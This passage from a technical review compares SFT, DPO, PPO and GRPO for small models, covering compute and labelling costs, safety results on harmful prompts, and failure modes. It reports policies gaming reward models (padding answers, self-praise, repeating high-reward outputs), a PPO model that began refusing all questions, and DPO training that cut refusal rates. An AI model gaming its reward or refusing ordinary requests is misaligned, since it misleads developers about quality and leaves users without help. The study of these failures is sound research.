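These ratios are about what one would expect. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so SFT takes the equivalent of three forward passes per answer. DPO processes two answers and also runs each through the reference model, so it takes the equivalent of eight forward passes, or about 2.7 times as much computation as SFT. Precomputing the reference probabilities would reduce the ratio to about 2 if the developer reused them over many passes through the data.

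DPO normally follows SFT, so a developer has to run both. The A100 timings probably depend on a memory-saving method, because full DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model needs 144 gigabytes and the largest A100 has 80.

### Measured costs of reinforcement learning

Hossain and Karmaker also trained with GRPO, which took about 80 hours on two to four H100 cards. That is 160 to 320 GPU-hours, or five to ten times as many as DPO. Each pass through the training set covered about 17,000 prompts with eight answers each, so the policy generated roughly 400,000 answers over three passes. Despite GRPO's extra computation, SFT scored highest on all four tasks at every model size. The tasks had known correct answers to imitate, which suits SFT. A formula calculated the rewards, so the GRPO figure doesn't include computation for a reward model.

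In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter medical model with DPO on one A100 GPU and with GRPO on four. GRPO used LoRA and five answers per prompt. The study gives no running times, so the GPU counts alone don't show how the two methods compare in cost.

A reward model requires extra memory and computing time. *Range-GRPO* (2026) compares its method with one that needs a trained reward model. That method used four graphics cards for the policy and a fifth for the reward model, and took 19 hours, including 2.6 to prepare the reward model. Range-GRPO took 16.3 hours on four cards by running the policy and an LLM judge alternately on them. Developers short of memory can therefore load the networks one at a time.

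PPO needs the most memory, but it isn't always the slowest form of reinforcement learning. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which had to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The reward came from tests of the result. PPO scored 33.8 with 128 attempts per update, while GRPO needed 512 to reach 32.9. The researchers estimate that the PPO run took 91 H100-hours and the GRPO run 342. PPO's value model made each attempt more informative, which saved time because generating attempts took up about 80% of GRPO's computing time.

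The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of preliminary training for the value model, but even 141 hours is less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods scored about the same and GRPO took 18–29% less computing time. Each figure comes from one training run, and the experiments used neither a reward model nor a KL penalty. They are good evidence that removing the value model doesn't always save time, but not of how long standard RLHF would take.

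None of these studies timed PPO and DPO on the same data and hardware. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) reports times for both on one dataset, but on different GPUs. DPO with LoRA took 150 minutes on an A40, and PPO took 106 minutes on an A100, a much faster card.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model costs 1.5 times as much with DPO as with SFT, and four to eight times as much with PPO. It pools results from different studies and doesn't give the hardware or run lengths. It isn't clear whether the multipliers include the SFT stage, reward-model training or tuning. The DPO figure is about half of what Savage and colleagues and Hossain and Karmaker measured. In the clause-extraction experiments, GRPO used 15 to 29 times as many GPU-hours as SFT. A developer would learn more from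 timing 50 steps of each method on the actual data than from these multipliers.

### Tuning

Developers also need more computing time than a single run takes, because they rarely get the settings right first time. Savage and colleagues tried four learning rates and three values of β. If they tested every combination for 1,000 steps, the DPO runs for summarisation took 32 hours per model. They then trained again, stopping where the validation error had levelled off. Liu and colleagues ran DPO for two and ten passes through the data to check that one pass was enough, and both longer runs made the model much worse.

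Tuning takes more computing time for reinforcement learning than for DPO because each run uses more and there are more settings to tune, including the number of answers per prompt and, for PPO, the value model's learning rate. Wei and colleagues used about 21,000 H100-hours for their language-model experiments, including tuning and evaluation. A developer would need far less, since they were studying the algorithms systematically, but one successful run of 91 hours may still follow many others.

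### What labels cost

DPO does not reduce the number of labels a developer needs, because it learns from the same kind of preference pairs as a reward model. The cost of labelling depends mainly on who or what compares the answers. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that replacing people with AI judges makes labelling cheaper but does not change how much computing reinforcement learning needs. Some rejected answers cost almost nothing to obtain. Hossain and Karmaker took most of theirs from the mistakes of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and Savage and colleagues used wrong options from medical exams.

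Expert labels are much more expensive. For one task, a physician on Savage's team sorted 2,400 patient messages by urgency and by who should reply. For another, three physicians checked and edited about 800 cases written by GPT-4. To compare six models, at least two physicians graded each model's answer to each of 410 open-ended exam questions. That comes to at least 4,920 grades, which would take 82 hours at a minute each.

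Liu and colleagues judged it too expensive to have specialists write out the reasoning for thousands of cases, so two experts prepared six examples and a language model generated the rest from the patients' records. Two specialists later reviewed 100 cases, but only for the SFT and GRPO models.

### When the saving is decisive

If a clinic paid physicians $150 an hour to compare 3,000 pairs of answers, at two minutes per pair, the labels would cost $15,000. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a DPO run as long as the one in Hossain and Karmaker would cost about $100, and a GRPO run would cost $480 to $960. These prices are assumptions, but at similar prices, choosing DPO would save at most 6% of the total. If GRPO made the model even slightly safer, the clinic should probably pay for it.

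The answer changes if the clinic has to try 12 settings, because DPO then costs about $1,200 and GRPO costs $5,800 to $11,500, which is close to the cost of the labels. It also changes if the labels are free, because computing then makes up most of the cost.

DPO's advantage is greatest when the clinic can't rent hardware, perhaps because patient records must stay in the building. For an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO with LoRA needs about 17 gigabytes of memory before activations, compared with 33 for GRPO with a separate reward model of the same size and 51 for PPO. Sharing one frozen base model could bring both GRPO and PPO below the 24 gigabytes available on a gaming card. However, the card would still have to generate every answer, and a run of several hundred H100-hours would take months on it. With DPO, the clinic could finish a run, test the model and try again.

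## Direct comparisons of RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning is worth the extra resources it requires only if it produces a better model than DPO from the same starting model and preference data. Few studies test this on small models, and even fewer measure safety. The two most useful safety comparisons used models from 2023, so their exact rates are outdated. Newer studies mostly measure chat quality and mathematics.

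### Four methods on the same pairs

Janiak and colleagues ran the broadest safety comparison. They trained separate copies of an SFT version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. Every copy learned from the same mix of about 9,700 general instruction examples and 10,800 safety pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The researchers also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers to a prompt and PPO's reward model picks one.

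The table gives false acceptance rates at temperature 0.1, where a model nearly always chooses its most likely next token. The first set of harmful prompts comes from the same source as the safety pairs, while BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are separate datasets.

| Training | Same source (2,465 prompts) | BeaverTails (700) | DataAdvisor (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
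| SFT, best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

PPO and DPO did far better than the other methods on unfamiliar prompts, but neither consistently beat the other. DPO answered 88 of the BeaverTails prompts and PPO answered 126, while on DataAdvisor DPO answered 26 and PPO answered 4. The choice of prompts can't explain gaps this large, although a second training run might have changed them. Sampling at temperature 1 also changes them, nearly eliminating PPO's lead on DataAdvisor (2.0% for PPO, 2.4% for DPO) and widening DPO's lead on BeaverTails (11.0% for DPO, 17.9% for PPO).

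The best-of-16 row uses PPO's reward model without training the policy further. Picking the best of 16 answers can move the output at most 1.8 in KL divergence from the SFT model, whereas the researchers let PPO move up to 6. The reward model was evidently good enough to teach refusal, but the policy had to move far from the SFT model to learn it.

At temperature 0.1, no method in the main comparison refused more than 2.2% of the harmless instructions. These were ordinary requests, such as estimating how long it takes to paint a room, and questions that merely sound dangerous would have been a harder test of over-refusal. The researchers had also tuned PPO's KL penalty specifically to avoid false refusals, which partly explains PPO's low rate.

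DPO's refusals were more useful than PPO's. After adjustment for how often each model refused, the LLM judge rated 56% of DPO's replies to DataAdvisor prompts, compared with 22% of PPO's, at least as good as the reference answer at explaining the danger or offering an alternative.

The SFT model was not trained on safety data, so the drop from 91.4% to 2.6% reflects the effect of the safety pairs as well as DPO. More SFT on the safe answers might have produced some of this drop. ORPO, which includes SFT on the chosen answers, produced about half of it.

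### Whether DPO was more factual

Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO preserved factuality best outside the training distribution, but their evidence is weaker here. The next table, again at temperature 0.1, shows how often the judge rated an answer to an instruction at least as good as the reference, and how many summaries of Reddit posts passed a classifier that checks for unsupported claims.

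| Training | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, harder instructions | Factuality, summaries | Conciseness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.0% | 75.8% | 83.0% | 53.4% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 58.4% |
| DPO | 63.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% | 31.7% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 37.8% |
| ORPO | 64.2% | 77.1% | 82.9% | 53.0% |

DPO and KTO scored higher than PPO for factuality on both sets of instructions, but their answers were also the longest. Length may have raised their scores, because the study defines factuality for instructions as accuracy and completeness together, and a longer answer is more likely to look complete. On summaries, where the classifier checks only for unsupported claims, there was practically no difference between the methods.

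The judge was also less reliable on this question than on safety. It agreed with human experts on 77.6% of factuality verdicts and 63.2% of conciseness verdicts. The experts had graded answers from four models other than the LLaMA models in the comparison.

The PPO figures also conflict with another table in the same paper, which gives error rates that would put PPO's factuality at 65.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.2% on the harder instructions, level with KTO. That table would also make PPO the wordiest method, with conciseness scores of 17% and 18%. The paper's discussion matches the figures in the table above, so those are probably the intended ones, but the claim that DPO is more factual than PPO shouldn't rest on them alone.

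PPO does not reliably produce short answers either. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post, calls the PPO models of Ivison and colleagues "extremely yappy" despite their good chat scores. Janiak and colleagues suspect that adding safety pairs to the training data weakened their reward model's preference for long answers.

They repeated part of the experiment on a Qwen2 model, at temperature 1 and without PPO. This time DPO did worse than KTO, answering 42% of the harmful prompts in both BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, compared with 17% and 16% for KTO. The figures for the SFT baseline look scrambled, since they imply that it answered almost no BeaverTails prompts but most of the others. Even so, the results show that DPO's low false acceptance rates on LLaMA don't necessarily carry over to another model.

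### How the starting model and the pairs changed the result

Xu and colleagues' experiments seem at first to favour PPO much more strongly. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. When both answers in a pair were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise they preferred the safer one. Published evaluation models that were not used in training then scored the results.

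With the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 93.1% of answers were safe after DPO, 98.6% after PPO and 100% after iterative DPO. PPO produced the most helpful answers, scoring 0.66 on a scale where Beaver, a published safety-trained model, scores zero. DPO scored −2.70 and iterative DPO −2.79.

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the researchers also varied the starting model and the preference pairs. The starting model was trained with either "general" SFT, which used ordinary instructions, or "safe" SFT, which added the safe answers from SafeRLHF.

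| Method | Starting model | Preference pairs | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | General SFT | – | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | General SFT | All | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | Safe SFT | All | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO | Safe SFT | Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO | Safe SFT | One safe and one unsafe answer only | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | Safe SFT | Fresh answers, labelled by a reward model | 99.9% | −2.96 |
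| PPO | General SFT | All | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Safe SFT | All | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| PPO | General SFT | Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| PPO | General SFT | One safe and one unsafe answer only | 94.9% | −8.04 |

The PPO model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and the DPO model 55.4% when both started from the same general SFT model and used all the preference pairs. The gap is much smaller in Xu and colleagues' main results because the DPO figure there is 95.8%, measured after the extra SFT and both rounds of filtering.

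The starting model affected safety much more with DPO than with PPO. Extra SFT on safe answers raised the rate of safe answers by 16 points for DPO and 0.1 points for PPO, though it made PPO considerably more helpful. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised DPO's rate by another 9 points. In such pairs, even the chosen answer is harmful, and DPO makes it more likely relative to the rejected one.

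When training used only the pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, the DPO model was about as safe as the PPO model and much more helpful, although DPO started from a better model. The PPO model had begun to refuse questions altogether, because its reward model was trained only to score safety and refusing is always safe.

This explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Janiak and colleagues used only safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the condition under which DPO matched PPO on safety here. They also mixed in general instruction data, which may be why their PPO model didn't start refusing everything.

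Iterative DPO also closed the safety gap. After one round of training on fresh answers, 86.7% of the model's answers were safe, and after two rounds 99.7% were. But the model's helpfulness remained well below PPO's.

Two features of the study favour PPO. PPO trained for five passes through the data and DPO for two. PPO's reward model also learned from the same dataset that the evaluation models came from, so these models may share some biases. PPO's lead was smaller on a separate dialogue dataset. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties, and this gap could easily be chance. Human judges preferred PPO's answers 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

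Xu and colleagues recommend running PPO with larger batches (512 answers instead of 64), normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model. These settings made little difference on dialogue, together raising the score from a separate reward model from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO scored 0.611, below even the basic PPO. The settings mattered much more for programming, where a 34-billion-parameter model went from solving 18% of introductory problems to 44%, but that model is not small. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 30.0% after SFT, slightly fewer (29.4%) after PPO with these settings, and 20.9% after iterative DPO.

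### Newer models and GRPO

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen's *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) is the closest recent study to a matched test. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using about 7,500 prompts from real users and an 8-billion-parameter reward model for all three methods. For DPO, the starting model wrote the answers and the reward model ranked them, so the pairs reflected the model's current behavior only at the start of training. They mainly studied models that reason before answering, but they also trained versions that answer directly, which the table shows.

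| Training | Llama: chat | Llama: PopQA | Llama: IFEval | Qwen: chat | Qwen: PopQA | Qwen: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.1 | 26.4 | 50.5 | 12.0 | 21.1 | 46.6 |
| DPO | 19.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 44.7 |
| PPO | 25.2 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 26.5 | 21.9 | 46.0 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 24.5 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 38.4 |

On chat, measured as the average of three tests graded by LLM judges, GRPO beat PPO and PPO beat DPO with both models. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, GRPO scored worst with Llama, below even the SFT model, but best with Qwen. On IFEval, GRPO was clearly the worst with both models. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether an answer obeys a rule such as avoiding commas.

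Some of GRPO's gain on the chat tests probably comes from style. After GRPO, Llama's answers averaged 166 more words and nearly seven more bullet points. The share of answers containing self-praise, such as a claim to be comprehensive, rose by 11 percentage points. Style is unlikely to account for the whole gain, because two of the three chat tests correct for length or style. Still, these results give a developer who wants an accurate model little reason to choose GRPO. The study did not test refusals.

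*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order for PPO and DPO. It compared 17 algorithms on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma in more than 3,500 training runs, with the same tuning budget for each algorithm. Its version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so it was closer to iterative DPO than to standard DPO. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred each trained model's answers to the SFT model's.

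| Method | Summarisation | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| DPO, with fresh preferences | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

DPO beat PPO by about 10 points on each task. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because each comparison used 200 prompts and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. GRPO, which is also a reinforcement learning method, did as well as DPO, so PPO's poor results probably don't apply to reinforcement learning in general.

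Tests on mathematics suggest that the better method may depend on model size. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on school word problems and tested each on 200 questions.

| Parameters | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 billion | 43.5% | 72.0% |
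| 14 billion | 74.0% | 75.5% |

Li found the crossover at a smaller size. DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO with 0.5 billion parameters, at 34.0% against 32.5%, but well behind with 1.5 billion. Li suggests that reinforcement learning starts to work once a model produces enough correct solutions to learn from. Both studies sampled four answers per question, and GRPO can learn from correctness only when a group of four contains both right and wrong answers. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, only 19% of its groups meet that condition, compared with 75% at a 30% chance.

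The 3-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which is odd because a larger model should do better. Mohammadi and colleagues used the same settings at every size and think these didn't suit the 3-billion-parameter model. In Li's experiments, the same Qwen model, before any further training, scored 10.7% when answers had to be in the required format and 62.9% with more lenient marking, so the dip may have more to do with formatting than with mathematics. Both studies also used correct answers as the reward for GRPO, which a clinic usually can't do.

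### Why the studies disagree

Tuning alone can produce or erase a difference between the methods. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, while DPO's fell only from 0.611 to 0.597, so the two methods nearly tied at 0.2. Spangher and colleagues gave every algorithm an equal budget, but for PPO they varied the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, and not the batch size, which Xu and colleagues had found very important for programming. Tuning can make even closely related losses look different. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) compared DPO, a length-normalised version and SimPO, and found that they performed similarly at their best settings but differed at others.

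Several of the gaps between PPO and DPO in this section are no larger than the 4.1-point difference Li found between two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed. The runs, both of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li had first fixed a common software default that made runs with different seeds identical.

Reward model quality probably explains part of why the two newer chat studies disagree. PPO beat DPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and lost with a 2-billion-parameter one. Spangher and colleagues report that training against a reward model gets harder as the reward model and the policy get smaller, and some of their policies received high rewards while repeating the same output. But they also trained DPO on fresher data than Bhaskar and colleagues did, so the reward model can't explain all of the disagreement.

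The match between the data and the model matters mainly for DPO. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result about coverage, which compares a policy's probability of giving an answer with that answer's frequency in the data. If a policy gives an answer half the time and the answer makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 50. DPO on fixed data is guaranteed to find the best policy only if this ratio is bounded for every policy that training might reach. Online reinforcement learning needs the bound only for the best policy, because it scores new answers during training. This fits the SafeRLHF results, where DPO improved greatly once the starting model was trained on the dataset's safe answers.

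### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would start every method from the same current small model, one that had already learned from safe answers. Otherwise, the results would mix the effect of new data with that of the algorithm. All the methods would use the same prompts, and one reward model would label all the answers. The test would compare DPO on another model's answers, DPO on the starting model's own answers, iterative DPO, PPO and GRPO. Each method would get the same computing budget for tuning its settings, including batch size and β, and at least three runs with different seeds. Repeating the test with a larger and a smaller reward model would show how much PPO depends on the reward model.

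The tests would need harmful requests from several sources, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and factual questions that give longer answers no advantage. They would also need to be large, because reliably distinguishing a false acceptance rate of 4% from one of 6% takes about 1,900 prompts per model, nearly twice as many as DataAdvisor has. The fairest comparison of the methods would be at the same rate of over-refusal.

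If DPO trained on the model's own answers matched PPO, a developer could keep the simpler method and use the saved resources to collect new preference pairs. If only iterative DPO matched PPO, the pairs would have to be renewed during training. If PPO or GRPO still outperformed iterative DPO with the same resources, that would be the first good evidence on a small model that reinforcement learning itself, and not just fresher data, improves results.

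## How each method fails

Both methods can leave a model worse than it was before preference training. RLHF usually fails because the policy exploits errors in the reward model. DPO can fail in much the same way, and it can also make the chosen answers less likely. The training statistics often keep improving while the model gets worse, so a developer who watches only those statistics will miss the decline.

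### Over-optimising the reward model

Early in RLHF, the answers that the reward model scores highest are mostly better ones. Later, more of the policy's improvement in score comes from answers that the reward model overrates, and eventually true quality falls even though the score keeps rising.

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take far too many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model instead. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model with PPO and tracked the policy's score from the InstructGPT model. Researchers still build on the result, although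 the models are now outdated.

The true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the results fitted

true score = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. The true score then peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4, and the whole gain has vanished by a divergence of 55. With b at 0.4, the peak is 1.79 and comes at a divergence of 20. Larger reward models gave better true scores, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton could fit every size by changing only b. A bigger reward model therefore lets the developer train for longer and get more out of it.

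Random error in the scores explains only part of this. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1 point above it in true quality. Selecting for higher scores still improves the answers, but only half as much as the scores suggest, so this kind of noise can't make true quality fall. For that to happen, the errors have to get worse as training changes the policy, which is plausible because its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from.

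More labels help up to a point. In the 2022 experiments, reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. A clinic with 3,000 labelled comparisons would be only just above the 2,000 threshold.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to the question with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each of 128 test prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote 8,192 answers, and a learned reward model picked from them. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the best true score they could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number.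 By their theory, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about a quarter. Realistic label noise, which changed a third of the labels, made the fit looser but did not change the trend.

The same theory suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a tighter limit wastes labels and a looser one risks over-optimisation. It doesn't give an exact limit, since that depends on how well comparisons on one prompt generalise to others. Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing answers with the formula for π* instead of training a policy, so PPO may behave differently.

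A KL penalty is the usual safeguard against over-optimisation, but it may help less than people expect. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though they cautioned that this could depend on their settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says the penalty considerably reduces over-optimisation but limits how much the policy can improve. In both cases, someone still has to decide how far the policy should move from the starting model.

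The warning sign is that the learned reward keeps rising while an independent measure falls. A developer can see this only by saving the policy at intervals and having people, or a different and preferably larger reward model, grade its answers. The simplest remedy is to keep the saved version with the best grades.

### Padding and other shortcuts

A reward model that overvalues length is easy to exploit. Suppose labellers slightly preferred fuller answers, and the reward model learned to add 0.005 for every extra word. If giving the correct dose adds 0.5, then 100 words of padding add just as much. A small model that hasn't learned the correct dose can still raise its reward by padding the answer.

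Small reward models seem particularly prone to this kind of mistake. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project to train reasoning models, compared reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose with size, from 92.0% to 95.2%. The scores that smaller reward models gave depended more on an answer's style and less on its overall quality. Policies trained against them also lost more of their chat score when the test corrected for style. The benchmark helped rule out bad reward models, but the highest-scoring one did not always produce the best policy.

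The developers chose the 72-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Answers became shorter and less repetitive, so padding isn't inevitable. They also found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's own training data could destabilise training or even make it collapse. This weakens one of the arguments for RLHF, because a clinic can use its 50,000 unlabelled questions only to the extent that they resemble the 3,000 it has labelled.

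RLHF can make a model worse at following instructions, even when the reward model is large. After RLHF, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a chat test rose from 71.7 to 89.9, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. The developers think this is partly because the reward model gives higher scores for qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions. They fixed this in a later stage, in which a program checked whether each answer had followed its instructions.

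A warning sign of padding is that answers get longer while length-corrected scores, or accuracy on short factual questions, stay flat. To counter this, a developer can use a larger reward model or balance the preference pairs so that the longer answer is not usually the chosen one.

### DPO over-optimises too

DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

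As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, and the formula from the 2022 RLHF experiments fitted the curve well. With a low β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of an epoch (one full pass through the data) and then got worse. IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards instead of an ever wider one, over-optimised least. Correcting for length did not solve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

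The explanation is related to Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, in which the DPO loss ignored an answer that nobody had labelled. In the 2024 paper's version, one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is then equally low whether the policy divides its answers between A and B or always gives an unlabelled answer C. Nothing steers the policy away from C during training, either. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, DPO's implicit KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training.

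This failure is hard to spot from the training curves. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the win rate and either the DPO loss or the model's accuracy at ranking pairs. Developers therefore have to generate answers and grade them to detect the failure.

The Pythia models were weak even in 2024, but newer models behave similarly. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.01. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that most DPO variants, including ones with extra safeguards, still over-optimised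 at that value of β. The obvious remedies are a higher β, at most one epoch of training, and frequent checks on generated answers.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO's other failure, likelihood displacement, is possible because the loss depends only on the gap between two answers' implicit rewards. Suppose that at β = 0.1 the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 4 during training and the rejected answer's falls by 10. The implicit rewards are now −0.4 and −1.0, so the gap has grown from 0 to 0.6 and the loss has improved from 0.69 to 0.44. But the chosen answer is about 55 times less likely than before, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. The lost probability has moved to other answers, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

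Displacement is often harmless. The reference model has usually had SFT on the chosen answers, so their exact wording starts out unusually likely, and almost any change to the model will lower that probability. In the Pythia experiments, win rates improved at first as the chosen summaries became less likely, and dropped only when their probability fell too far. If the probability moves to a paraphrase, users are unaffected. Displacement is more dangerous when few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where several studies have found that DPO hurts performance, and it applies equally to drug doses.

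Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where probability moves during DPO. They began with the simplest case they could find, in which each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred token and one rejected token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

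| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
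| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, probability shifted to other ways of writing the preferred one. When they had similar meanings, some of it shifted to tokens that meant the opposite. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

DPO can make a model favour the opposite of the preferred answer even as its loss improves. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a token becomes more likely when its list points in the same direction as the model's internal state. DPO pushes that state along the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and each list has only two numbers, one for denial and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes"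 at (−1, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, −1), so the denial cancels and the update favours less emphatic tokens. "Yes" is the least emphatic, so it gains most. If "No", "Yes" and "Never" start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a push of size 2 in this direction changes these to 0.21, 0.78 and 0.005. The loss improves because "No" is now 44 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, but the model usually outputs "Yes".

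### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A model has an internal state, a long list of numbers, before it writes each token. Adding up these states over the chosen answer gives a vector H_c, and doing the same for the rejected answer gives H_r. The score is

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c.

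The score is high when the rejected answer's states point in the same direction as the chosen answer's, meaning that the model represents the two answers similarly. Computing it takes one forward pass through the data.

To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in a general preference dataset, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, with no exceptions among the five groups. In the lowest-scoring groups, that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so even answers with very different wording can cause it.

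Two models refused less often after ordinary safety training, even though its only aim was to make them refuse more. In this training, each model wrote two answers to every harmful prompt in a test called SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
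| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training prompts, but the rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models already refused most harmful requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and probability shifted to answers that complied. Training only on pairs in which both answers complied caused the same problem.

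Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made the models refuse more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answers to the loss prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models also caused no displacement.

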